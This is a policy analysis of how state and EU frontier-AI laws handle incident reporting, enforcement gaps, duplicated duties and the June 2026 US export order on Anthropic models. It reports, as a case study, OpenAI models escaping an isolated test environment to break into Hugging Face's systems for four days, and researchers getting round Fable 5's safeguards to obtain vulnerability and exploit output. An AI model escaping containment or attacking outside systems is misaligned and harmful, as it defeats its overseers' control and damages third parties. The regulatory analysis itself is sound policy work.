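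California's emergency office might still have learned about the intrusion in October, from the quarterly summaries of internal risks that large developers send it.

New York and Illinois had no law in force yet, but their laws define an incident almost exactly as California's does and would probably have led to the same result.

The strongest case for a duty to report rests on EU rules. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and a break-in by the model seems to count as one. OpenAI could reply that the AI Act covers models on the European market and that the prototype was never on it. That argument is much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if the company was offering it in Europe at the time. If OpenAI knew by 13 July what its models had done, it had until 18 July to report, three days before its public post. Its posts that month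 don't give the date its security team first noticed the activity.

Even a clear breach of that duty would have carried little immediate risk, because the Commission could not fine developers until 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI identified its models.

In its account of the attack, OpenAI describes telling Hugging Face, as well as the maker of the flawed software and the owners of other affected services, but mentions no regulator. European lawmakers could learn of the attack from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's public posts, and it is unclear whether OpenAI also told the AI Office privately. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms in Europe, complained that Europe had responded with "silence".

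US federal law imposed no specific duty on AI developers to report such an incident. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the intrusion as an example of why it was needed. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that developers would have to report dangerous events only if they occurred outside "structured testing". The intrusion began inside a structured test, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report it. The draft dates from 13 July, before anyone outside the two companies knew about the attack.

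It is harder to say whether weak rules helped cause the intrusion. Afterwards, OpenAI imposed stricter controls on its research systems and acknowledged that they slowed its work. That fits under-deterrence, because the company had not thought those controls worth the delay while outsiders bore part of the risk. But OpenAI had isolated the test environment, and the models escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. A careful company under strict rules might have made the same mistake, though the threat of a fine for poor containment would have given OpenAI more reason to monitor the test closely.

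SB 53 failed to bring to light an event of exactly the kind it was meant to reveal. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own precautions and lets the government check their claims. The report concludes that California still needs to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

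In November 2026 an expert panel convened by Newsom recommended that the state set its own safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also proposed reporting more kinds of incident and shortening the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. Covering more kinds of incident is the more important change. The panel also wants an emergency shutdown power, but that helps only once somebody has noticed a problem, and this attack lasted four days.

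Training remains the least regulated stage. Neither the AI Act nor the state laws generally require a developer to show an outsider its safety tests before it trains a model or lets its engineers use one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants federal law to require a risk assessment before each of those steps. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he also wants companies to report serious incidents publicly.

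### Developers and services out of reach

Even if California fixed all of this and every American developer obeyed, people could still download models from developers that California has no practical way to punish.

The best open-weight models come from China. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by only six to seven months. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. If the gap stays the same, anyone could download a model in early 2027 that is about as good at hacking as GPT-5.6 Sol.

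The EU can regulate such a model because offering a download to Europeans counts as placing it on the market, but it can collect a fine only if the company has assets or sales within its reach. If a developer earns €10 million a year in Europe and no one can make it pay a €15 million fine, it can expect to lose at most the €10 million.

American states are in an even weaker position. CSIS counted three models trained with more than 10^26 operations, none of them Chinese, and a developer that earns little may also fall below the revenue threshold. A foreign open-weight model can therefore fall below the compute threshold, avoid the main penalties and be beyond the regulator's practical reach. This gap mainly affects the release of models, but regulators outside the developer's home country have even less influence over how it trains a model or uses it internally.

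American rules may still affect Chinese developers indirectly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to cyclists riding in a leader's slipstream. Chinese developers train on American models' answers, copy methods that American companies have already tested, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages. If American companies held new models back for another six months of testing, Chinese developers would have about six months less to learn from.

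This makes strict American rules less futile than they look, but only if the rules slow the leading developers or keep their work hidden. A law that merely required the leaders to publish more documents would not delay Chinese developers, and could help them slightly.

Treating every open-weight release as dangerous would also be a mistake. When Hugging Face was attacked in July, it first tried to defend itself with Anthropic's models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work. It then switched to an open-weight model from Z.ai, as Fortune reports. A rule keeping that model out of the United States would have made it harder for Hugging Face to defend itself.

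A developer within a government's reach can sometimes arrange its business so that the law doesn't apply. For example, it could use a model internally to design drugs or write software, and sell only the results. Its customers would never use the model itself, so SB 53's release duties might not apply. European law is harder to avoid this way because it also covers some internal use.

The EU has a different weakness. A developer can avoid most of the AI Act by excluding Europe in its contracts, but its model, running in a California laboratory, could still break into a European company's computers.

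There is little public evidence that AI developers arrange their services this way mainly to escape safety rules. Chinese companies have rented chips abroad to get around American export controls, but those controls burden them heavily. SB 53 is much less burdensome, so few companies would reorganise to avoid it. They would have more reason to do so if California adopted its panel's stricter proposals.

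### Enforcement in Brussels

The European Commission can punish a developer only if it finds out about a violation, proves it and is willing to impose a fine. It took a first step in August 2026, when the AI Office sent formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, dates the requests to 29 August, while other accounts give 24 August.

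One of the two sets of requests asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. These questions cover only part of what went wrong in July. A company could describe excellent monitoring of its customers while revealing very little about how it contains a model during testing.

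The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Some of them may not be late, because the deadline for older models is August 2027. If most are late, that would be a bad sign, because a missing summary is about the easiest violation to spot. An official only has to look on the company's website, whereas checking whether a company tested its model properly before using it internally requires access to its systems and experts who understand them.

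The AI Office has few such people. Soares reports that it has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI puts the number working on enforcement at about 35. That is roughly one person for each company that received the second set of requests, without counting the work of examining frontier models. For a single incident, OpenAI brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess its models' behaviour, as well as the security company CrowdStrike.

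The Commission has asked for 38 more employees, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them worked on enforcement, the enforcement staff would roughly double. Until then, Touzet wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This is probably right for catastrophic risk, but smaller companies could then expect even less scrutiny. The law also lets a business that builds on someone else's model file a complaint against the model's developer, according to Mondaq, and the complaint can become the basis for an inquiry. These customers can report misleading documents, but they can't see how the developer trains the model or uses it internally.

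The Commission also has to consider how the United States will react. In July 2026, the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law on large online platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

A threat of retaliatory tariffs can protect a company even if nobody carries it out. Suppose the Commission could fine an American developer €600 million. It expects the fine to prevent €800 million of harm to Europeans, but sees a one-in-five chance that it would provoke tariffs costing European exporters €5 billion. The expected cost of the tariffs is €1 billion, so a Commission that cared only about Europe would not impose the fine. A developer that foresees this will spend less on safety, because it is less likely to be fined. The threat weakens deterrence at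 every stage the EU regulates, but only for companies whose governments can retaliate.

It is too early to tell how much this affects the AI Act. The Commission announced the Google fine despite the Trump administration's hostility to its digital rules, so pressure does not always prevent enforcement. But Google's case was about competition between platforms, and a fine for failing to report an incident or test a model would rest on newer law and more disputed science. SaferAI and other organisations urged the Commission to use its powers early because they thought companies would judge it by the first few months. Touzet expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

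### Reputation, lawsuits and voluntary testing

Legal gaps matter less if something else makes developers careful. Amodei thinks competition for staff and customers does this to some extent. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do so. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some recruits mention safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, though he thinks the effects are usually good. His larger objection is that Anthropic's own standards are too low, so it would not be enough for other companies to compete to match them.

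Some companies go further than the law requires. OpenAI named itself as the source of the attack on Hugging Face while the victim didn't know whose models were responsible. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Yet Amodei said that only a law could ensure widespread compliance.

Reputation also works only when people find out what a company did. In July an outside victim noticed and published its findings, so OpenAI had reason to expect that the truth would come out. If the models had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, the company could have kept quiet without harming its reputation. Public cases of honest disclosure are therefore weak evidence of how often companies stay silent.

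Lawsuits can reach conduct that the safety laws miss. CalMatters reports that in November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. The state can therefore try to hold a developer responsible in court for events that the developer doesn't have to report under SB 53. The threat of such lawsuits is a deterrent, and it may prove stronger than SB 53's fines.

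Courts usually can't act until someone has suffered harm, so a near miss gives people little to sue for. Suppose a company's poor containment lets an AI system escape ten times. The first nine escapes do no damage, and the tenth costs victims €50 million. If the victims win full compensation, the company pays the right amount for that case. If the tenth escape instead does €100 billion of damage, the company will go bankrupt long before it has paid. Fear of a lawsuit might make companies take more care, but lawsuits can't replace duties to report near misses, which would let regulators act on the first nine escapes.

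California has tried to use the threat of lawsuits to encourage outside audits. Under laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, a developer doesn't have to hire an auditor, but an audit can help reduce its liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. This incentive will mostly appeal to companies that expect to pass an audit.

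Voluntary testing has a similar problem, because the company decides how much outsiders see and what they may publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but without the evidence readers can't check METR's conclusions for themselves.

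An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may also withhold criticism. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Newsom's panel suggests that state officials consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own.

The federal government's voluntary tests take place before release, which is too late for some dangers. Officials might never see a prototype that a company does not plan to release. The more capable of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was such a prototype.

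Reputation, lawsuits and voluntary tests probably make companies most careful with products that millions of people use, because mistakes in those products are public and the victims can sue. These pressures have much less effect on training and internal use, where the laws are also weakest.

### What a single regulator would change

Some of these gaps would remain even if a single global regulator, with a similar number of specialists and the same kinds of rules, replaced separate regulation by several governments.

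A single regulator would still miss capable models that took little computing to train. Having several governments helps here, because the EU's lower computing threshold covers models that the American states' laws do not. A single regulator would also have missed the Hugging Face intrusion if it had used California's definition of an incident. These gaps come from legislators' drafting choices, and each legislature can close its own without waiting for the others. The shortage of technical staff would also remain, though a single regulator could stop several offices from examining the same documents.

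Poor coordination played some part in July. California had authority over the company, but its law didn't require a report. EU law plausibly did, but the EU would have needed American help to inspect the laboratory. A single regulator with Europe's definition and California's access could have demanded a report within five days and then sent inspectors.

The gap in regulators' reach is mostly a coordination problem, because a single global regulator could apply the same rules to Z.ai and OpenAI before either published a model, and a company could not avoid those rules by withholding its model from one market. Even a global regulator could not recall weights that people had already downloaded, or stop a company from training a small model on a large one's answers.

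Trade pressure is the clearest case, because only another government can threaten tariffs. A single regulator would not face such threats, although developers would focus all their lobbying on it.

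## Duplicated duties and over-deterrence

When governments write their laws separately, a developer may have to do the same work more than once. Repeating the work does little harm if it takes an afternoon. The duplication becomes over-deterrence if it keeps a useful model off the market or forces a company to pay for precautions that protect nobody.

### One breach, four governments

Suppose the imaginary San Francisco company has released its model, signed the EU's code of practice and become a large developer under the state laws. A customer uses the model to look for weaknesses in its own network. The model goes beyond its instructions, breaks into a Belgian hospital's network and disables the medication records for several hours. A patient gets the wrong dose and is injured. The company learns all this at nine in the morning on Monday 1 March 2027, when the reporting duties in all four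 laws are in force.

Under the EU's code this is a serious cybersecurity breach. In California, New York and Illinois it is probably a critical safety incident, because a frontier model escaped control and hurt someone. The patient is Belgian, but the state definitions do not depend on where victims live.

| Recipient | Deadline | Contents | What the company can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York: an office of the Department of Financial Services | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | The date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short, plain statement of what happened | Nothing, because this is the first report |
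| Illinois: the emergency management agency and the attorney general | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | Same as New York | All of New York's text |
| EU: the AI Office | Saturday 6 March | Dates, victims and harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the company's response, and any advice for officials | The date and the plain statement |
| California: the Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 16 March | Same as New York | All of New York's text |

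New York's duty appears in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), Illinois's in the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly, and California's in a copy on the legal website Counsel Stack. The table takes the European deadline from METR (2026), a guide that compares the four laws.

One page of text, finished by Thursday morning, would therefore serve all three states, though the company would still have to submit it through each state's channel, and to two offices in Illinois. If other patients were still in danger, it would also have to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours. That authority would probably be Belgian, so a single phone call might satisfy all three states.

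The deadlines start at different times. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that New York's starts once a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, while California's starts when the company discovers it. A company that had good evidence on Monday but was certain only on Friday would owe New York a report by Thursday, and could argue that California's 15 days began on Friday.

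The European report takes more work, and it is only the first of several. The states let a company amend its report but don't require it to. The EU's code requires an update at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If the company resolved this incident on 1 June, it would have to send the AI Office three updates, and a final report by 31 July that also explains the root cause. In total, it would write five reports for the EU and a single page for the three states. Merging the state laws would reduce its work very little, because most of the work comes from the EU's requirements.

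If the hospital's staff had noticed the problem in time and nobody had been hurt, the company would still have to report to the EU, but probably not to the states, because they define an incident narrowly. Reports to all four governments are therefore likely only after the worst incidents.

Fritz and Giardini object in *ProMarket* that companies dealing with an incident will spend considerable resources notifying various authorities when they should be limiting the damage. This worry is reasonable for the first three days, when the engineers who know what happened are also the people who can stop it. But a short statement shouldn't take them long, and the EU accepts an incomplete first report.

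Fritz and Giardini's stronger point is that the EU and Brazil are adding AI notices to those that data protection and cybersecurity laws already require. If the model had copied patients' files, the hospital would have had 72 hours to tell a data protection authority and would have needed the developer's help to explain what happened. A government could reduce this kind of duplication by itself, because it wrote all the laws involved.

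### Frameworks, evaluators and archives

Safety frameworks overlap more than incident reports do. California's and New York's requirements are nearly the same, and Illinois will add its own in 2028. A European framework must also cover harmful manipulation, explain how the company decides that a risk is acceptable, and name who is responsible for each part of the work. One long document could cover all these requirements.

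A company might still prefer to write two documents, one public and one for the AI Office. METR notes that the state laws make a developer's published commitments binding. If the company included its promises to the AI Office in the public document, a state attorney general might try to enforce them. Some duplication may therefore come from companies' own caution.

Requirements for outside evaluation overlap much less. The EU's code calls for independent evaluators for most new frontier models, and then at least every six months for a company's most capable ones. The states require only a statement of how far such evaluators took part, which the company can copy from its European report. Illinois's yearly audit and an outside evaluation can't replace each other because they check different things. An evaluator might try to get the model to help with a biological weapon, while the auditor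 would check whether the company had run the tests it promised. The auditor could still use the evaluator's report as evidence.

Record-keeping is the easiest duty to combine, because a company can keep one archive and delete each file when the longer retention period ends. The EU's code requires companies to keep a model's documentation for ten years after its release, and incident records for five. Illinois requires them to keep audit reports for as long as a model is in use, plus five years. If a company releases a model in 2028 and retires it in 2031, the Illinois period ends in 2036 and the EU's ten-year period ends in 2038. If it retires the model in 2036 instead, the Illinois period ends in 2041, after the EU's.

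### Paperwork, delay and several fines

Duplicate rules can cost a developer money by making it repeat paperwork, release its models later or pay several fines for one breach. Suppose reporting the hospital incident to the first state takes 40 hours of staff time at €500 an hour, or €20,000, and adapting the report for each of the other two states takes five hours. The duplication then costs €5,000, which a company with €20 billion in annual revenue receives in about eight seconds.

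Delay can cost far more. METR reports that the EU's code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days, or four weeks, with a model before release. If a new model would bring in €10 million in profit a day, a four-week delay would cost the company €280 million, and its customers would lose whatever they would have gained from using the model in that time. If three other governments required the same and the tests had to run one after another, the delay would be 16 weeks and the company would lose €1.12 billion. If all four tests ran at the same time, the company's loss would stay at €280 million.

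The state laws don't require any such wait. A developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model, and Illinois's annual audits aren't tied to a release. The federal government's voluntary tests take place before release, so they could add to the delay if a company chose to take part and began them only after the European evaluation.

Duplicate fines are also small currently. If the company told nobody about the hospital, the EU could fine it up to €600 million. The three states could add €3 million, or 0.5% more, assuming a dollar equals a euro and each missed report is one violation. As of December 2026, only the EU and California can fine a developer for the same failure under their frontier laws, and both have been able to do so for just four months.

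The states have also prepared for a future federal reporting rule. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes clauses in all three laws that let developers meet certain state duties by following an equivalent federal standard. These clauses would reduce paperwork but not necessarily the number of fines. If a developer uses them, breaking the federal standard also violates the state law, so one missed report could lead to one federal penalty and three state penalties.

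Opinions about compliance costs are much more common than measurements of them. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a high-risk system worth about €170,000, such as software that screens job applicants, and that checking compliance would add another €3,000 to €7,500. The estimates drew on a Commission-funded study that broke the duties into tasks and calculated the cost of the staff time. They were forecasts made before legislators added the duties for general-purpose models, so they are of little use for estimating a frontier developer's costs.

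Weinberg's *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* calls the cost of US state laws such as SB 53 "a rounding error" for frontier companies. This is an opinion, but a rough calculation supports it. If the imaginary company employed 50 people on compliance at €300,000 each, it would spend €15 million a year, less than 0.1% of its revenue. Even if a third of their work repeated work already done for another government, the company would waste €5 million a year.

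The burden would be heavier for a start-up with €50 million in revenue, since five such employees would cost it €1.5 million, or 3% of its revenue. The state laws exempt companies of this size from the framework and the audit, but not from reporting incidents. The AI Act makes some allowances for small companies, but any developer that crosses its compute threshold has the same basic duties, whatever its revenue. A small developer is therefore more likely to suffer from the EU's rules alone than from their overlap with American ones.

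None of the four laws requires a developer to disclose what it spends on compliance, so outsiders have to rely on what companies choose to tell them. Companies that want fewer rules have a reason to overstate the cost.

### Products that reached Europe late

Over-deterrence is easiest to see when a company refuses to sell a product in a country. Fritz and Giardini think this is already happening. Their examples are that Meta delayed its AI tools in the EU, Apple would not bring its AI to Europe, and OpenAI left China in 2024. Most of these decisions had little to do with frontier AI rules, and some did not last.

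In June 2024 Ireland's data protection regulator asked Meta to postpone training its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta agreed, and delayed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, because it thought a version without this material would be second-rate. It launched the assistant there in March 2025, at first only for text. The same regulator's questions about privacy had earlier delayed the EU launch of Google's Bard chatbot until July 2023.

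In July 2024 Meta also announced that it would withhold from the EU its upcoming open-weight Llama models that could interpret images, blaming an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. It continued to offer its text-only models there. The dispute was again about training on Europeans' data. The licence for Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, still gave no rights to companies based in the EU. This case fits over-deterrence best, because European firms lost access to a model that others could download for free, though one body of law seems to have been enough to cause this without duplicated duties.

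In June 2024 Apple held back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to open some functions to rivals. The features reached European iPhones in the spring of 2025. Apple gave the same reason in September 2025 for withholding live translation through its earphones, which it released in the EU that December.

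The EU's duties for frontier models began only in August 2025, so they did not apply when Meta and Google made these decisions or when Apple held back Apple Intelligence. A company might have stayed out of Europe because it expected these duties, but Meta's and Google's disputes with the Irish regulator and Apple's complaint about the Digital Markets Act are simpler explanations. Companies may also exaggerate regulation's role, since blaming the law sounds better to customers than admitting that a product is unfinished. A long list of late launches in Europe is therefore weak evidence against any particular law.

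China is a better example of an AI law keeping products from users. Fritz and Giardini report that Apple removed generative AI apps from its Chinese app store in response to new rules. But these were one government's rules, so this isn't a case of duplicated duties. OpenAI's departure from China is a weaker example, because it had never officially offered its services there.

The most dramatic withdrawal of 2026, when Anthropic switched off two models in June, also followed an order from a single government.

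Evidence about training is harder to find, because a company can cancel or move a training run without telling anyone. In two known cases, the reason was something other than overlapping rules. Anthropic postponed a run in November 2026 to strengthen its own safeguards, and Chinese developers have rented computers abroad to get around American export controls. Overlapping safety rules also give companies little reason to move a training run. A company in San Francisco that trained its model in Norway would still need to comply with the EU's rules to sell in Europe, and with California's because of where it is based.

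### A thousand bills and three frontier laws

The loudest complaints about duplication concern the American states. In *1,000 AI Bills* (May 2025), Frazier and Thierer warned that legislators had introduced about a thousand AI bills in just over four months, and argued that Congress should replace this growing patchwork with national rules. In early 2026 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, put that year's count at 1,200 and described it as 50 states going in 50 directions, according to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*. By June, state legislatures were considering more than 1,500, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026).

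Commonplace reports that states enacted only 136 of the 1,136 AI bills proposed in 2025, and that only 26 of those regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. It also describes a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that favours stronger protections for children and families. The institute counted 276 AI-related state laws enacted between 2023 and 2025, of which 33 regulated private businesses. Most of the others had purposes such as funding research, setting up task forces or clarifying that laws against child pornography cover AI-generated images.

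This is a good answer to anyone who treats bills as laws, but the number of laws could still grow quickly. If the two counts use the same definition, about four-fifths of the 33 laws date from 2025. If legislators passed the 1,500 bills of 2026 at the 2025 rate, about 34 more laws would regulate private businesses, and the total would roughly double in a year.

The number of laws is also a poor measure of their burden. Colorado's AI act, which would require extensive reports on discrimination in areas such as hiring, could cost businesses more than a dozen narrow chatbot laws would. Commonplace concedes that critics find the act too broad and vague. In spring 2026, however, the act had not taken effect and legislators were revising it.

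The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants one national standard. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that experience with other digital technologies shows that a regulatory patchwork is costly, confusing and self-defeating. Kevin Frazier, who also works with Cato, warned in a statement from the institute that the country's hopes for AI would "drown in red tape" if states kept regulating out of fear.

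Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, gave more specific reasons at a debate in December 2026. According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Schruers worried that states would define AI products differently and that small businesses would withdraw from states where compliance was too hard. He also cited laws that require websites to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they can collect to do it.

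These are serious problems for a small company that sells software to employers or runs a website in all 50 states. They have little to do with the rules for frontier models, which apply to a handful of developers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are at most two of the 33 laws in the institute's count, and Illinois added the third frontier law in 2026. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center says the three laws appear coordinated, share definitions and core duties, and create "a coherent compliance regime".

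The frontier laws might become less similar. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, plans to reintroduce a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. If it copied California's definitions, developers would have one more office to report to. Michigan's bill would create more work. According to CSIS, it would cover models that cost more than $5 million in computing, if the developer had spent over $100 million on such models in the past year. It would also require outside audits, and let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. A developer would have to apply a separate test to find out which of its models Michigan covered, and might need a second auditor if the one it used for Illinois did not meet Michigan's requirements too.

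Cato's argument would be much stronger against 20 laws like Michigan's, each with its own definitions, than it is against the three that exist. Even then, companies might follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. Commonplace mentions the fear that laws in California or New York would become a national standard in this way. A single standard would reduce duplication, but people in the other states would have had no vote on it.

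### What a second regulator adds

Supporters of overlapping rules argue that a second regulator can catch what the first one misses. The earlier arithmetic supports this for regulators that search independently, but four offices that read the same company's report do not. Sending that report to more offices helps only if one of them overlooks it or fails to act. If the company doesn't notice that its model broke into the hospital, or decides to hide it, none of the four receives a report.

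Multiple regulators add more to oversight when each gets different information. The EU would hear about a breach that injured nobody, while the states would hear about some cases of deception that had not yet done harm. The European Commission can test a model itself. California receives summaries of risks from internal use and protects employees who report dangers, and Illinois will have its auditors. All three states accept reports from members of the public, so a nurse at the hospital could alert California even if the developer did not.

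These differences make overlapping rules more valuable, but they also make compliance expensive. If every government asked for exactly the same things, a company could comply cheaply, but the additional regulators would learn almost nothing new. The three nearly identical state reports are therefore the best candidates for merging. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing confidential safety reports among states through a platform that financial regulators already use, so that more officials could read a report without the company having to file it again.

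Better evidence on what the additional regulators contribute should come soon. From 2027, California must publish combined figures each year on the incidents it has reviewed. New York must do the same from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. The figures will be anonymous, so outsiders won't be able to match individual cases. But if two states with the same definition reported very different totals for the same period, at least one would probably be missing incidents. Ziosi and colleagues say that how California sorts incoming reports is one of the early choices that will shape how it manages AI risks for years. The states' definition is narrow, however, so there may be too few incidents for a useful comparison.

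Duplicated duties have probably not yet over-deterred frontier developers. Companies of their size can easily afford the repeated paperwork, the second and third fines are small, and the best-known delays in Europe had other legal causes. The AI Act's fines might still be too high for the harm they prevent, but that would be a fault in one law rather than a failure of coordination.

This is most likely to change through delay. If several governments began to require their own approval before release, and each waited for the previous one to finish, useful models could reach people months later. Governments could guard against this with little effort by agreeing in advance that their tests can run at the same time.

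## Conflicting obligations in practice

Frontier developers can easily afford to comply with duplicate obligations. They came closest to facing contradictory obligations in June 2026, when the US government barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was negotiating for access to Mythos.

### The June 2026 export order

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it gave a preview version to only about 200 organisations, including the US government (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). These organisations were to find and fix weaknesses in important software before criminals could exploit them.

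European officials also wanted access. In May, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic offered ENISA access late that month. The two sides then spent months negotiating the type and extent of that access, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

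On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went on general sale. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. According to David Sacks, the former White House adviser, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (relayed in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

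At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. From then on, it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, in the United States or abroad. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, a customer later alleged in a lawsuit that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties.

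Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a French student in Boston. If 100 million foreigners had used the models, a filter that stopped 99% of them would still have let a million through and left the company exposed. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

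Some organisations, including the security company Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos preview. Constantin adds that ENISA lost access, but Business Standard describes the agency as still negotiating for it at the time. ENISA therefore probably lost the prospect of access rather than access it already had.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous the flaw was. Sacks compared it to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. These are Anthropic's own tests, but they are specific enough for others to repeat, and the government has not published its evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued on the day of the order, argued that applying this standard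 to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic still supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law.

The Commission said it was studying the effects on European users. Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that Europe needed more technological independence, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. The Commission could do little else, because the AI Act lets it restrict the sale of a model but not require a company to offer one.

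On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule for Mythos 5. It lifted the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called Washington's approach volatile and said it undercut safety and governance worldwide.

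### The order's legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes an immediate licence requirement on a single company without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends such letters about chip sales to China and keeps them private. Bloomberg obtained and published this one on 16 June.

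The letter relied on two provisions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The second provision fits the order badly because it concerns a short list of countries, whereas the order covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds. Harvard Law Review adds that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

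Another objection is that export law covers technology, and it is unsettled whether querying a model on someone else's computers transfers any. Rozenshtein describes a theory that would help the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so if hacking software is such an item, an answer that explains how to build it could itself be an export. But this theory would justify blocking those answers rather than the whole model, unless Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop them. The legal question would then depend on the same disputed facts about the flaw.

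Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the government restricted access by nationality because it wanted the models withdrawn for everyone and had no other law it could use at once. The president's emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is for directing what companies make, not for recalling products, and no American agency can recall an AI model as it might a drug. If Christakis is right, the worldwide shutdown was close to what the government had wanted from the start, and the French politicians who called the order a "kill switch" against Europe misread it.

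The nationality test was still a poor way to separate dangerous users from harmless ones. Even if Anthropic had been able to apply it exactly, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a French hospital's security staff could not.

No court has settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued, among other things, that the order went beyond the export statute. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

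### No European duty to break

The American order in June did not conflict with European law, because no European rule required Anthropic to let ENISA test Mythos. ENISA advises on cybersecurity and does not enforce the AI Act, and Anthropic had offered it access voluntarily.

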